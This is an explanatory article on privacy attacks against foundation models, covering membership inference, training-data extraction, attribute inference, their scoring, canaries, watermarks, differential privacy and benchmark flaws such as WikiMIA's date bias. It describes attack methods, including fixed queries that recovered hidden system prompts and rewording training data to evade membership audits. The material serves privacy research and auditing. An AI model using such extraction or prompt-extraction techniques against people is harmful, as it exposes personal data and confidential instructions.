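# Privacy Risks in Foundation Models: Membership Inference, Data Extraction and Their Treatment in Trustworthiness Surveys

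## What a foundation model can reveal and how attacks are scored

A foundation model, such as those behind chatbots, coding assistants and image generators, is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Much of the data comes from the public web, which contains personal information that nobody posted for this purpose, such as home addresses and passwords posted by mistake. Privacy research on these models studies how much of that information an outsider can recover, mostly using two attacks. In membership inference, the attacker decides whether a given item was in the training data. In data extraction, the attacker gets the model to reproduce the item. Both attacks depend on the probabilities a model assigns to text.

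### Probability and loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, the software picks a token using those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats. The same prompt gives the same output each time if the software always picks the most likely token, but outputs vary if it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities.

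The same calculation works on text that already exists. One feeds the text in, reads off the probability of each actual token given the tokens before it, and multiplies. The product shrinks fast, as Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, illustrate: if every token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 90%, the passage as a whole has a probability of about 0.5%, and at 100 tokens the figure is 0.0027%. To compare texts of different lengths, researchers average the logarithms instead. With T tokens in the text,

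loss = −(1/T) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + … + log p(token T | all earlier tokens)].

The loss for the passage above is 0.105, using natural logarithms. A low loss means that the model assigns the text high probability. Papers such as *Fast-MIA* (2025) also use perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is 1.11 here. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token.

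Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the loss on the training texts. A text the model was trained on therefore tends to have a lower loss than a similar text it was not trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) starts from the oldest attack based on this difference, which sets a cutoff and labels every text with a loss below it a member of the training set.

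Low loss can have other causes. Proverbs and licence boilerplate are easy to predict whether or not a particular copy was in the data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. An earlier team had searched for short prompts that make a model produce a chosen sentence, and had counted success as proof of memorization. One success was the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing all the shots one doesn't take. Cooper and colleagues repeated this with Meta's Llama 2 13B, then tried a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training data ended. This also worked. The model may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but this procedure can't show that it did. A comparison with matched text that the model certainly never saw could show it, counting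 only the excess over the results for that text.

### Three kinds of leak

A foundation model can leak material supplied while it is in use, as well as its training data. This material can be the user's own prompt, an uploaded picture, documents that the software retrieves from a company database, or the hidden instructions of the firm that built the application. It is part of the model's input and does not have to be stored in the weights. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) cites work in which a small set of fixed queries, such as a request to repeat every sentence in the conversation, recovered more than 60% of hidden prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

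The third is a trait the model infers about a person. A model can guess where somebody lives from their choice of words, or where a photograph was taken from its contents, even though no document states the answer. *PANOPTICON* (2026), a paper on leakage from material in a model's input, stresses that such leaks do not rely on memorization. Removing a person's records from the training data would therefore do little to prevent them.

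Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, divide incidents more finely, into five types. They separate chats exposed by the provider (through a breach, a court order or a misleading consent screen) from material that an AI agent passes on, and they add the gathering of scattered public facts by a model that searches the web. They sorted 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and found that 48.4% dealt with training-data leakage, 43.6% with exposed chats and under 8% with everything else. They conclude that the field is focusing on the wrong problems. The counts support the claim that some types are neglected, but they can't establish which harm is larger. Much of the 43.6% also concerns private or decentralized computation rather than provider breaches or consent.

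### One record, several attacks

Suppose a web page contains the line "Maren Oduya, 503-555-0142". The person and the number are invented.

In membership inference, an attacker who already has the whole line tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. Carlini and colleagues define this as a game in which a challenger trains a model on a dataset, then flips a coin to decide whether to pick an item from that dataset or a fresh item from the same source. The attacker sees the item, queries the model and guesses which it was. If the attacker wins more often than chance, the model carries some trace of its training items. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change a trained model, also limits the attacker's success in this game. For Oduya, a correct guess establishes that her line, or something very close to it, was in the training data. If that data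 was a general web crawl, this is nearly harmless, because the attacker already had her number. But if a hospital trained the model on records of patients with a rare disease, an example NIST uses, membership reveals that a person has the disease.

A model has memorized an item if its weights store that particular item, so that the model gives it unusually high probability. In this example, a tester would feed in the line up to "555-" and read off the probability of "0142". A blind guess at four digits has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. If the model gives the correct digits a probability of 5%, and gives far lower probabilities to the digits of comparable numbers it never saw, it has memorized the number. The tester must know the correct digits and be able to see the model's probabilities.

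Extraction means that the model writes the number out. An attacker who began with only a name can now call her, which is why *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) ranks extraction as the more severe threat. For extraction to count, the prompt must not contain the number, because a capable model will repeat whatever it is told to. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues told the open model OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat 3,000 training passages and 3,000 unseen ones, it reproduced both sets at equal rates. The attacker must also be able to tell a real number from a plausible invention. NIST reports that some models reveal email addresses at rates above 8%, but that they may attach an address to the wrong person. A standard way to identify real data is to generate a lot of text and run membership inference on it, so the two attacks are often used together.

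A failed extraction is much weaker evidence than a successful one. If no prompt yields the number, the line may still have been in the data, since models don't memorize everything they train on, and the prompts tried may not bring out what they do memorize. Successful membership inference doesn't imply that extraction would work either, because a model can assign a text slightly higher probability after training on it and still be very unlikely to generate it. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) examined the 1,000 texts that their attack scored as most likely to be in a small model's training set. Of these, 713 were members, so the attack gave a useful signal. Yet the easiest of the 713 to extract would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of appearing at least once, or around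 a 1 in 100,000 chance per attempt.

An attacker can also use a model to deduce a trait, which is called attribute inference. For example, the attacker pastes in some of Oduya's forum posts and asks where the writer lives, and the model answers Portland because of a remark about a tram line. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes the two attacks by mechanism, with extraction drawing on memorized content and attribute inference on reasoning about the context.

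### What the attacker can see, and when the data got in

At minimum, an attacker sees the model's text output, as in an ordinary chat window. If the attacker also sees token probabilities, they can compute a loss. If they have the full weights, which anyone can download for an open-weight model, they can compute exact probabilities for any text and can also alter or retrain the model.

Commercial interfaces fall between the first two. According to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), they typically return the probabilities of at most the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Some vendors now withhold even those. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support log probabilities. On Google's forum, the user J_Kvt reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*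 that the feature works with Gemini 2.5 Flash but returns nothing with the newer models. Forum posts are weak evidence of company policy, but these are consistent with *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026), which says that many proprietary models do not expose the numbers most attacks depend on. The attack in that paper uses only the text the model generates.

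Papers use the labels for these levels inconsistently. NIST calls an attack "white-box" if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, "black-box" if the attacker can send queries but knows little or nothing else, and "gray-box" for anything in between. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) counts access to token probabilities as gray-box, while Hayes and colleagues describe attacks that use the loss as black-box. A "successful black-box attack" may therefore be impossible to run against a chat product, so it is worth checking what the attacker could read. Some attacks also need resources unrelated to the interface, such as the one by Hayes and colleagues, which involves training many reference models, with and without the text in question, on data like the target's.

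A record's exposure also depends on when it reaches the model. Pre-training, the first and largest stage, uses terabytes of web text. Mireshghallah and Li cite a count of about 12,000 working passwords and access keys in a single monthly archive of Common Crawl, a public copy of the web that many developers train on. Fine-tuning then adapts the model with a smaller and often more sensitive dataset, such as a company's internal documents or users' conversations. According to Mireshghallah and Li, by September 2025 all the major providers they examined trained on consumer chats unless the user opted out. Finally, private material can reach the model through prompts when people use it. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) found that, among the personal details that reach a model, birthdays, email addresses and home addresses are especially prone to leak.

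Du and colleagues cover the same stages and find membership inference weakest against pre-training data, because training typically uses each text only once, among an enormous variety of others. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller and are often used several times, so each record affects the model more. Examples in the prompt are the most exposed because there are only a few and each one visibly changes the answer. Results from one stage therefore don't necessarily apply to another.

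### Scoring an attack

A membership inference attack scores each document and labels those above a cutoff as members. The true-positive rate is the share of members it labels as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it labels as members. Lowering the cutoff raises both rates. The ROC curve plots one against the other for every possible cutoff. The area under it, the AUC, equals the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the attack separates members from non-members perfectly.

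If an attack with a true-positive rate of 2% at a false-positive rate of 1% is run on 10,000 documents, 100 of which are members, it flags 2 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members. Only 2 of the 101 flagged documents are therefore members. These rates are similar to measured ones. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran six published attacks on the Pythia family of open models, and the best true-positive rate at 1% false positives was 2.5%.

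Here is the same example with the true-positive rate held at 2% and the false-positive rate reduced.

| False-positive rate | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 99 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 2 | about 10 | 17% |
| 0.01% | 2 | about 1 | 67% |

The attack finds no more members in the last row than in the first, but its flags are now reliable enough to be useful. This is the main reason researchers report the true-positive rate at a low, fixed false-positive rate. The reliability of a flag also depends on the share of members among the candidates. In a test set of 5,000 members and 5,000 non-members, the attack in the first row would flag 100 members and 50 non-members, so two thirds of its flags would be right. The ratio of the two rates does not change with the share of members, so a flag from this attack always doubles the odds that a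 document is a member. An attacker who starts with odds of 1 to 99 would still have odds of only 2 to 99 after a flag.

Average accuracy can hide the harm an attack does. Carlini and colleagues compare an attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses on the rest with one that is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Their accuracy is identical, but only the first harms anyone. Accuracy also misled in a real test on an image classifier, where the simple loss attack reached 60% by recognizing non-members. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its membership predictions should be most reliable, it was right 48% of the time, which is worse than chance.

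Establishing a low false-positive rate requires many known non-members. With N of them, the calibrated test that Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues propose can certify a rate no lower than 1/(N+1), so a claim of 0.01% needs at least 9,999. The non-members must also resemble the members, because a difference between the two sets, known as a distribution shift, can make a worthless attack look excellent. Wang and colleagues give an extreme case in which every training document starts with the same stock phrase, so anyone can pick out the members without consulting the model.

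Privacy is one aspect of a model's trustworthiness, along with fairness, security against misuse, and truthfulness. A model can do well on one and badly on another. Trustworthiness surveys review these properties together, which leaves little room for each. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, groups membership inference, attribute inference, verbatim extraction and the copying of whole models under data privacy, though these attacks differ in what the attacker needs and what a success would prove.

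## Theory: when an attack proves that data was used

An attacker looking for Maren Oduya's phone number can tolerate a few wrong guesses, but a newspaper that accuses a developer of training on its articles has to convince a judge, who will want to know how often the same method would accuse a developer who never used them. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody outside the company can determine this rate for a commercial model.

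### Membership inference as a hypothesis test

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, the explanation that the tester hopes to rule out. Here, the null hypothesis is that the developer did not train the model f on the item x. This is vague because it covers training sets that contain a near-copy of x as well as training sets that nobody would ever assemble. Zhang and colleagues make it precise with a thought experiment. The developer collects a dataset D that includes x and flips a coin. On heads they train f on all of D, and on tails they remove x before training. The null hypothesis is that the coin came up tails.

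The tester then chooses a test statistic T(f, x), a number computed from the model and the item. The loss on x is the usual choice. LiRA, a likelihood-ratio attack, instead compares how probable that loss would be with and without x in the training data. Last comes the rejection region S, the set of values that the tester will treat as evidence of membership, such as every loss below 2. The false-positive rate is

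FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], taken over models f trained on D without x.

In this formula, the item x stays fixed and the model varies. Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the examples), so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models, with different losses on x. One could measure the false-positive rate directly by training, say, 1,000 models on D without x and counting how many have a loss on x inside S. If 10 do, the rate is about 1%. The true-positive rate can be measured the same way, using models trained with x included.

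Most papers use the same name for a different number, the share of non-member texts that the attack flags on a single fixed model. Much of the dispute is about whether that number can substitute for the one above.

### Why an outsider can't measure the rate

Researchers can retrain a small model when they know its dataset, but they can't do this with ChatGPT. Outsiders don't know what is in D, which is why there is a dispute, and they usually don't know the training procedure. Even if they knew both, training a new large model for every sample would cost far too much. Zhang and colleagues examine three ways around these problems and reject all of them.

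The most common way to estimate an attack's false-positive rate is to collect texts that the model can't have seen, usually because they appeared after its training data ended, and count how many the attack flags. Zhang and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose that when x is absent from the training data, the loss on x is 0 in half of all training runs and 1 in the other half, while the loss on every other unseen text is always 1. A tester who flags losses below 0.5 will falsely accuse the developer of training on x half the time, yet a check on a million other unseen texts will give a false-positive rate of zero. The example is contrived and isn't evidence that real models often behave this way. But the burden of proof is on the accuser, and a tester with access to only one trained model can't rule this behavior out.

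Using later texts as non-members also introduces a distribution shift. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, takes its members from before 2017 and its non-members from after 2023, so a mention of a 2023 referendum reveals that a text is a non-member.

Some researchers have therefore built "debiased" comparisons. One team compared preprints posted in the month before the open model OpenLLaMA's reported data cutoff, February 2023, with preprints from the month after. Simple text classifiers could not tell the two groups apart. However, the method covers only texts published close to the cutoff, while the texts that models memorize best tend to have been online for years, accumulating copies. Reported cutoffs can also be wrong, and some developers add newer data without announcing it. The developer may also have copied the website a year before the cutoff, in which case none of the candidate texts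 were in the training data, even though the site's older pages were.

The remaining workaround compares a published text with unpublished counterparts, such as a newspaper's earlier drafts. Final versions are usually more polished than drafts, so a model might assign them higher probability even if it never trained on them. Publication also changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list on which "Leo Osborne" was just as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer then removes every excerpt of the books from its training data. The Potter version will still be far more predictable to the model, because it has trained on encyclopedia entries, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. A fair comparison would require replacing Potter with Osborne across the whole web and retraining the model.

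### How far the objection reaches

The argument shows only that the error rate is unknown, so the rate could still be low. The argument is strongest when someone accuses a developer of using one particular text. In such cases, near-duplicates can also cause false positives. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on news articles and tested for articles that were absent from the training data but had a syndicated or lightly edited version in it. Their membership test, with its cutoff set for a 1% false-positive rate using reference models that had seen neither version, flagged 99.7% of these absent articles. It flagged absent articles without near-duplicates at close to the intended rate, so the cutoff itself was sound. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference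 Attacks*, had already found that attacks often misclassify the neighbours of a training item as the item itself.

This flaw comes from not knowing D, as Zhang and colleagues hold. Liu and colleagues say it would remain even with perfect access to retraining, but that seems too strong. In the coin-flip version of the null hypothesis, the developer deletes only x, so the near-copies stay in the data, and anyone able to retrain on the developer's real dataset would get the right rate. Liu and colleagues' own experiment on Wikipedia text supports this, since an auditor who calibrated with the near-copies present identified the exact passages almost perfectly.

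One reply is to give a guarantee for a list of texts instead of for each text. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) produces a list of suspected members and limits the expected share of wrong entries in it. Each candidate gets a p-value based on how many known non-members look at least as much like training data, and a standard correction for multiple tests then determines how long the list can be. On WikiMIA with a target of 5%, 4.94% of the entries were wrong, against 13.11% for an earlier method. Averaging over a long list does help with the "bad" model, because unusual behaviour on one text matters less. But the guarantee assumes that the known non-members resemble the non-members among the candidates. WikiMIA meets that condition because all its non-members are recent. In a lawsuit, the articles that the developer didn't use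 would mostly be old, but the proposed known non-members again date from after the cutoff.

These problems don't prevent developers from using membership inference to audit the privacy of their own models, a use that Zhang and colleagues themselves accept. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes this use from contested claims of membership and treats the internal audit as a game in which the model's owner plays both sides. The owner knows the training data and can set aside a random portion before training, so that members and non-members differ only by chance. Retraining a large model a thousand times is impractical for developers too, but an audit measures how much the model reveals across many records, and one model with a random held-out set is enough for that. The audit can't give the error rate for one named record, and poor results from current attacks don't rule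 out a better attack later.

### The rank test

They propose a test whose false-positive rate can be calculated. Before publishing, the data's owner draws a string x uniformly at random from a set X of candidates and publishes only that one. The owner later computes the model's loss on every candidate and rejects the null hypothesis if x is among the k candidates with the lowest loss.

Suppose the developer did not train on x, and x influenced nothing else in the training data. The model then carries no information about which candidate the owner drew. Take any such model. Its ordering of the candidates is fixed, and at most k of them can occupy the first k places. Since the draw was uniform, the probability that x is one of those k is at most k/|X|, where |X| is the number of candidates. This is true of every model that training might have produced, so it is also true of the average over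 them:

FPR ≤ k/|X|.

A news site could attach a random nine-digit identifier, one of a billion possibilities, to an article. If a test treats a top-10 rank for the real identifier as evidence that the article was used, its false-positive rate is at most one in 100 million. This bound requires no retraining. It also holds for a model that behaves oddly on one identifier, because such a model causes a false accusation only if the site happened to draw that identifier.

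In practice a tester would probably rank the real identifier against a random sample of alternatives, and the size of the sample limits how strong the claim can be. Ranking first among a million candidates supports a false positive rate of one in a million. Testing many identifiers also raises the rate. A site that tests 1,000 of them and reports only the best has to multiply its rate by 1,000, so a top-10 result among a billion would still support a rate of one in 100,000.

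A random string planted for this purpose is called a canary. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding one in the code of a web page, where crawlers will collect it but readers won't see it and quote it elsewhere. This satisfies the proof's two assumptions, that the string is drawn uniformly at random and that it doesn't influence other pages. The model may still not memorize the string, so a failed test is only weak evidence that the page wasn't used for training.

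Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, point out that canaries are useless for models that already exist, and that crawlers could start filtering out meaningless strings. They instead use random strings already on the web, such as cryptographic hashes and shortened links. Because the format is public, a tester can generate any number of equally likely alternatives, and Rossi and colleagues generated 127 for each real string. If the model never trained on the collection, each real string should be equally likely to take any position when ranked against its alternatives.

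Single strings gave a weak signal. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, an attack using the loss had an AUC of 0.586 across the whole training collection. Pooling 100 strings was enough to detect training data. The p-value was 0.0031 or lower for every training subset tested, on three Pythia models and OLMo 7B, while it ranged from 0.066 to 0.96 for collections outside the training data. The generator has to be exact, since even using upper-case instead of lower-case letters produced false positives. As the Potter example suggests, a positive result shows that the strings were somewhere in the training data, but not that they came from a particular site, because programmers copy hashes from site to site.

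### Watermarks and long extraction

Watermarking spreads the random choice over a whole text. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the publisher's software slightly favours green ones when it writes or rewrites the text. Zhang and colleagues reproduce a passage with 28 green tokens, where chance would give about 9. The probability of this happening by chance is about 7 in 100 trillion. A model trained on watermarked text picks up some of the preference for green tokens, and researchers have detected it when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. As with canaries, the owner makes the choice at random and so can calculate the probability of a false alarm. However, the owner has to alter the text before releasing it.

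Extraction needs no preparation. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a rank test in which the target has to come first among all plausible continuations of a prompt. If those continuations are about equally likely beforehand, then

FPR ≲ (number of prompts tried) / (number of plausible continuations).

If a model continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", this doesn't prove that it trained on that sequence, because there is really only one plausible continuation. The opening of a news report has a huge number of plausible next paragraphs, so reproducing the original one is much stronger evidence. This explains the usual advice to look for long, unpredictable passages and to keep prompts short. The formula supports this advice but doesn't provide a number, because nobody can count the plausible continuations and they are never equally likely. Calibrated extraction tests are one way to get a number.

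Extraction is also weaker evidence of the exact source than it appears. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and collected 50-token sequences that the models could complete word for word from the first half. They deleted those sequences from the data and trained new models, which still completed about 40% of them. Near-duplicates explained many cases, and others were simple patterns such as counting. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the completion rate fell to about 1%. They then fine-tuned a model on overlapping fragments of a text until it could complete the text without ever having seen a long stretch of it. So a long, unpredictable passage in the output is very good evidence that its wording reached the training data in some form, but it can't show which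 copy the developer took.

### When the developer rewords the data

Besides making false accusations, an attack can miss data that was used, and a developer who expects to be tested can try to cause this. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) describe a dispute in which a prosecutor submits a text and queries the model, with access to token probabilities. The accused developer may have reworded its training data in any way that preserves the meaning. A judge who never sees the data applies a fixed cutoff to the attack's score. Ertan and colleagues call an attack robust if its score barely changes when a paraphrase replaces the text, and they argue that evidence should meet this standard.

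To test nine attacks, they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on original texts and on machine-written paraphrases, then queried it with the originals. The table gives results on ordinary web text for the strongest attack, which compares the model's loss with another model's. They trained only a small set of added weights in these runs.

| Training text | AUC | True-positive rate at 1% false positives |
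|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.916 | 18.5% |
| Paraphrased | 0.681 | 3.4% |
| Paraphrased, with facts and structure removed | 0.569 | 1.5% |

Paraphrasing did not make the models less useful. Other language models graded their answers to questions about the material, and the average score was 52.8 after training on paraphrases, 49.5 after training on the originals and 47.8 without fine-tuning. But when Ertan and colleagues updated all the weights, the attacks still had an AUC between 0.7 and 0.8, so rewording hid the data only partly. The training also made three passes over small datasets, and rewording an entire pre-training collection would take much more work.

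The robustness standard requires membership inference to detect training on paraphrased text, which it was never designed to do. If a developer trained only on a paraphrase, then "this exact text was not in the training data" is the correct answer, even though a copyright owner may have good reason to object. Rewording reduces true positives without raising false ones, so the k/|X| bound still holds, and an identifier that still ranks in the top 10 of a billion is as strong evidence as before. The practical threat is that the canary may be removed before training. The milder paraphrasing method keeps identifiers intact, but the harsher one strips out a document's structure, and a developer worried about canaries could delete every random-looking string.

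### Differential privacy limits every attack

The opposite approach is to guarantee in advance that no attack will work well. Differential privacy does this, usually by adding noise during training. In the definition that Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, use, a randomized procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

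Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and delta (δ) allows one probability to exceed that limit by a small amount, often one in 100,000 or less. Smaller values mean more protection.

The limit on membership inference takes one step. Let D contain x, let D′ be the same dataset without x, and let S be the set of all trained models for which the attack answers "member". The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate and the one on the right is the false-positive rate, both over retrainings, as in the hypothesis test:

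TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

This applies to every attack, including those not yet invented and those by an attacker who knows all the other records. When δ is small enough to ignore, the caps on the true-positive rate are as follows.

| ε | e^ε | Cap at 1% false positives | Cap at 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 55% | 0.55% |
| 8 | 2,981 | none | 30% |

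At epsilon 8 and 1% false positives, the formula gives an upper bound of 2,981%, which has no effect because TPR cannot exceed 100%. Applying the definition to the models that the attack does not flag, with the datasets swapped, gives a second bound, TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − FPR − δ). This bound is 99.97%, which barely restricts the attack.

A model trained at epsilon 8 can be better protected than that number suggests, because a single pair of epsilon and delta is a crude summary of what the noise does. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) works out the full trade-off curve for an image classifier trained at epsilon 8 and delta 0.00001. At 10% false positives, no attack on it can exceed a true-positive rate of 61%, although the pair alone would allow nearly 100%. At 1% false positives, the cap is about 22%.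 Terada and colleagues found a similar gap for the 2020 US Census, which reported an epsilon of 19.61. At 1% false positives, the underlying guarantee is as strong as a plain epsilon of 4.25, which is still weak because it allows a true-positive rate of up to about 70%.

An auditor can also use the inequality to find a lower bound on epsilon. If an attack reaches 8% true positives at 1% false positives, δ is negligible and sampling error is small, then epsilon is at least ln 8, or 2.08, so a developer who claimed 2 has made a mistake. *That which we call private* (2019) used this reasoning to get lower bounds on a model's actual epsilon. Rossi and colleagues extend the inequality to rankings. If training satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, a real string appears in the top k of |X| candidates with probability at most k × e^ε / (|X| − 1 + e^ε). With epsilon at zero, this bound is k/|X|,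 as in the rank test. With epsilon at 2, a canary that occurs in one record has at most about a 7-in-100-million chance of reaching the top 10 of a billion, so strong privacy protection would also prevent an honest owner from using such a canary to prove that their data was used.

### Repeated facts and the choice of record

The guarantee covers one record at a time. If Oduya's number is on ten pages and each page is a record, removing it means changing ten records, so the definition has to be applied ten times and the ratio grows from e^ε to e^(10ε). An epsilon of 0.5 per page then becomes 5 for the phone number, and at 1% false positives the simple bound gives no limit once epsilon passes 4.6. A developer can therefore report a low epsilon for a model that reproduces a widely copied address.

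Developers also have to decide whether a record is a sentence, a document, or everything one person wrote. The same epsilon is a much stronger guarantee when it covers everything a person wrote than when it covers one sentence. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) defines privacy at the level of the person, comparing datasets that differ in all of one user's contributions. This suits messages typed on a phone, where the author is known, but is harder to apply to web pages, which often have several authors or none that can be identified.

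Even when differential privacy is applied per person, it protects the people who wrote the text, while privacy often concerns the people the text is about. If three friends mention Oduya's illness in their own messages, a guarantee for each friend limits what the model reveals about that friend's messages, but Oduya wrote nothing and so has no record to protect. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) makes this its main objection to relying on differential privacy for language. It argues that private information spreads across many people's texts and overlaps between them, so probably no one can draw record boundaries that match what people want kept private. A secret shared within a group is still private, but the guarantee weakens with each additional person who writes about it.

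## Membership tests on released language models

Canaries and differential privacy have to be in place before training starts, but most membership tests target models that somebody else has already trained and released. Researchers usually test these models with attacks that need little compute, because they train no reference models and pass the text through the target only a few times. For a while, these attacks seemed to work.

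### How the cheap attacks score a text

Each attack reduces a text to one number and compares it with a cutoff. The oldest uses the loss itself, so it also flags any text that is easy to predict. Later attacks try to correct for this.

One correction divides the model's loss on a text by the text's compressed size under zlib, a standard compression library. Repetitive boilerplate has a low loss but also compresses very well, so its ratio is not unusually low. A low loss on text that compresses poorly suggests more strongly that the model was trained on it.

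The neighbour attack compares the text with altered copies. A second language model, trained to fill in blanks, makes the copies by replacing some words with plausible alternatives. The attacker then subtracts the target model's average loss on the copies from its loss on the original. If the target model trained on "the meeting is on Tuesday at noon", that wording should have a lower loss than the same sentence with "Thursday".

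*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Min-K% attack. Shi and colleagues reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few tokens with very low probability, and that a text from the training data has fewer of them. The attack takes the logarithm of each token's probability and averages the lowest K% of these values. A higher average suggests that the text was in the training data. They tried values of K from 10 to 50 and chose 20.

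Take the sentence "The ferry to Skarvik leaves from the old tannery pier", counting each word as one token. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Model that never trained on the sentence | Model that did |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| ferry | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| to | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Skarvik | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| leaves | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| from | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| the | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| old | 0.10 | 0.10 |
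| tannery | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| pier | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With K at 20, the attack keeps two of the ten tokens, "Skarvik" and "tannery". Their average log probability is (−6.91 − 6.21)/2 = −6.56 for the first model and (−3.91 − 3.51)/2 = −3.71 for the second. The loss changes much less, from 2.47 to 1.90, because it also averages in the other eight tokens, whose probabilities are the same in both models.

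Min-K% has its own blind spot. As *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out, it tends to mistake unseen texts made up of common words for members. A sentence like "we went to the shop and then came home" has no improbable words, whatever the model trained on. Min-K%++ addresses this by judging each token against the alternatives at that position:

token score = (log p − μ) / σ,

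where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability over the tokens the model could have produced there. It then averages the lowest K% as before. A probability of 0.001 for "Skarvik" counts heavily against membership if the model gave "Bergen" 95%, but hardly at all if a thousand towns were about equally likely. The calculation requires probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which commercial interfaces don't return.

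ReCaLL measures the loss on a text alone and again after a prefix of passages that the attacker knows were not in the training data, then divides the second loss by the first. The unfamiliar prefix is meant to disrupt the model's predictions more for training texts than for other texts. A rise from 2.0 to 2.4 gives a ratio of 1.2 and suggests membership, while a loss that stays at 2.5 gives a ratio of 1.

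### WikiMIA and the problem of dates

Shi and colleagues needed texts of known membership to test Min-K%, but most developers don't publish their training data. They built WikiMIA, the benchmark split by date, from 394 Wikipedia articles about events before 2017 and 394 about events in 2023. Models trained on Wikipedia had very probably processed the older articles, and the 2023 events happened too late to be in the training data of the models tested. Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72 over five models, compared with 0.67 for the plain loss.

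They ran a similar test on GPT-3 with books, using 50 that ChatGPT had memorized and 50 first published in 2023. Min-K% reached an AUC of 0.88. They used those books to choose a cutoff, then tested 100 others from Books3, a collection that includes copyrighted books. For nearly 90% of these, the attack labelled more than half of the excerpts as training data.

The labels in WikiMIA are sound, but its members and non-members also differ in age. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, trained a bag-of-words classifier, which only counts the words in a text, on 80% of WikiMIA and tested it on the rest. Without using a language model, the classifier reached a true-positive rate of 94.7% at 5% false positives, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack, Min-K%++. Even a rule that labelled a text a member if every date in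 it fell before 2023 reached 52.3%.

Das and colleagues beat the best reported attack in this way on eight datasets. On the book test, their blind attack had an AUC of 0.914, which fell to 0.803 when no author appeared in both the training and test portions. The cutoff that Shi and colleagues used on the 100 books may therefore have detected signs of a book's age, so their result is weak evidence of what GPT-3 trained on.

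Narrowing the gap in dates between members and non-members removes only part of the problem. One dataset pairs preprints from all years up to a model's data cutoff with preprints from the following month. Das and colleagues labelled a preprint a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later, which caught 10.6% of members with no false positives. The best attack caught 5.9% at 1% false positives. In the "debiased" comparison described earlier, where both groups came from within a month of the cutoff, checking for telltale words from a list still caught 2.7% of members at 1% false positives, against 2.5% for the best attack.

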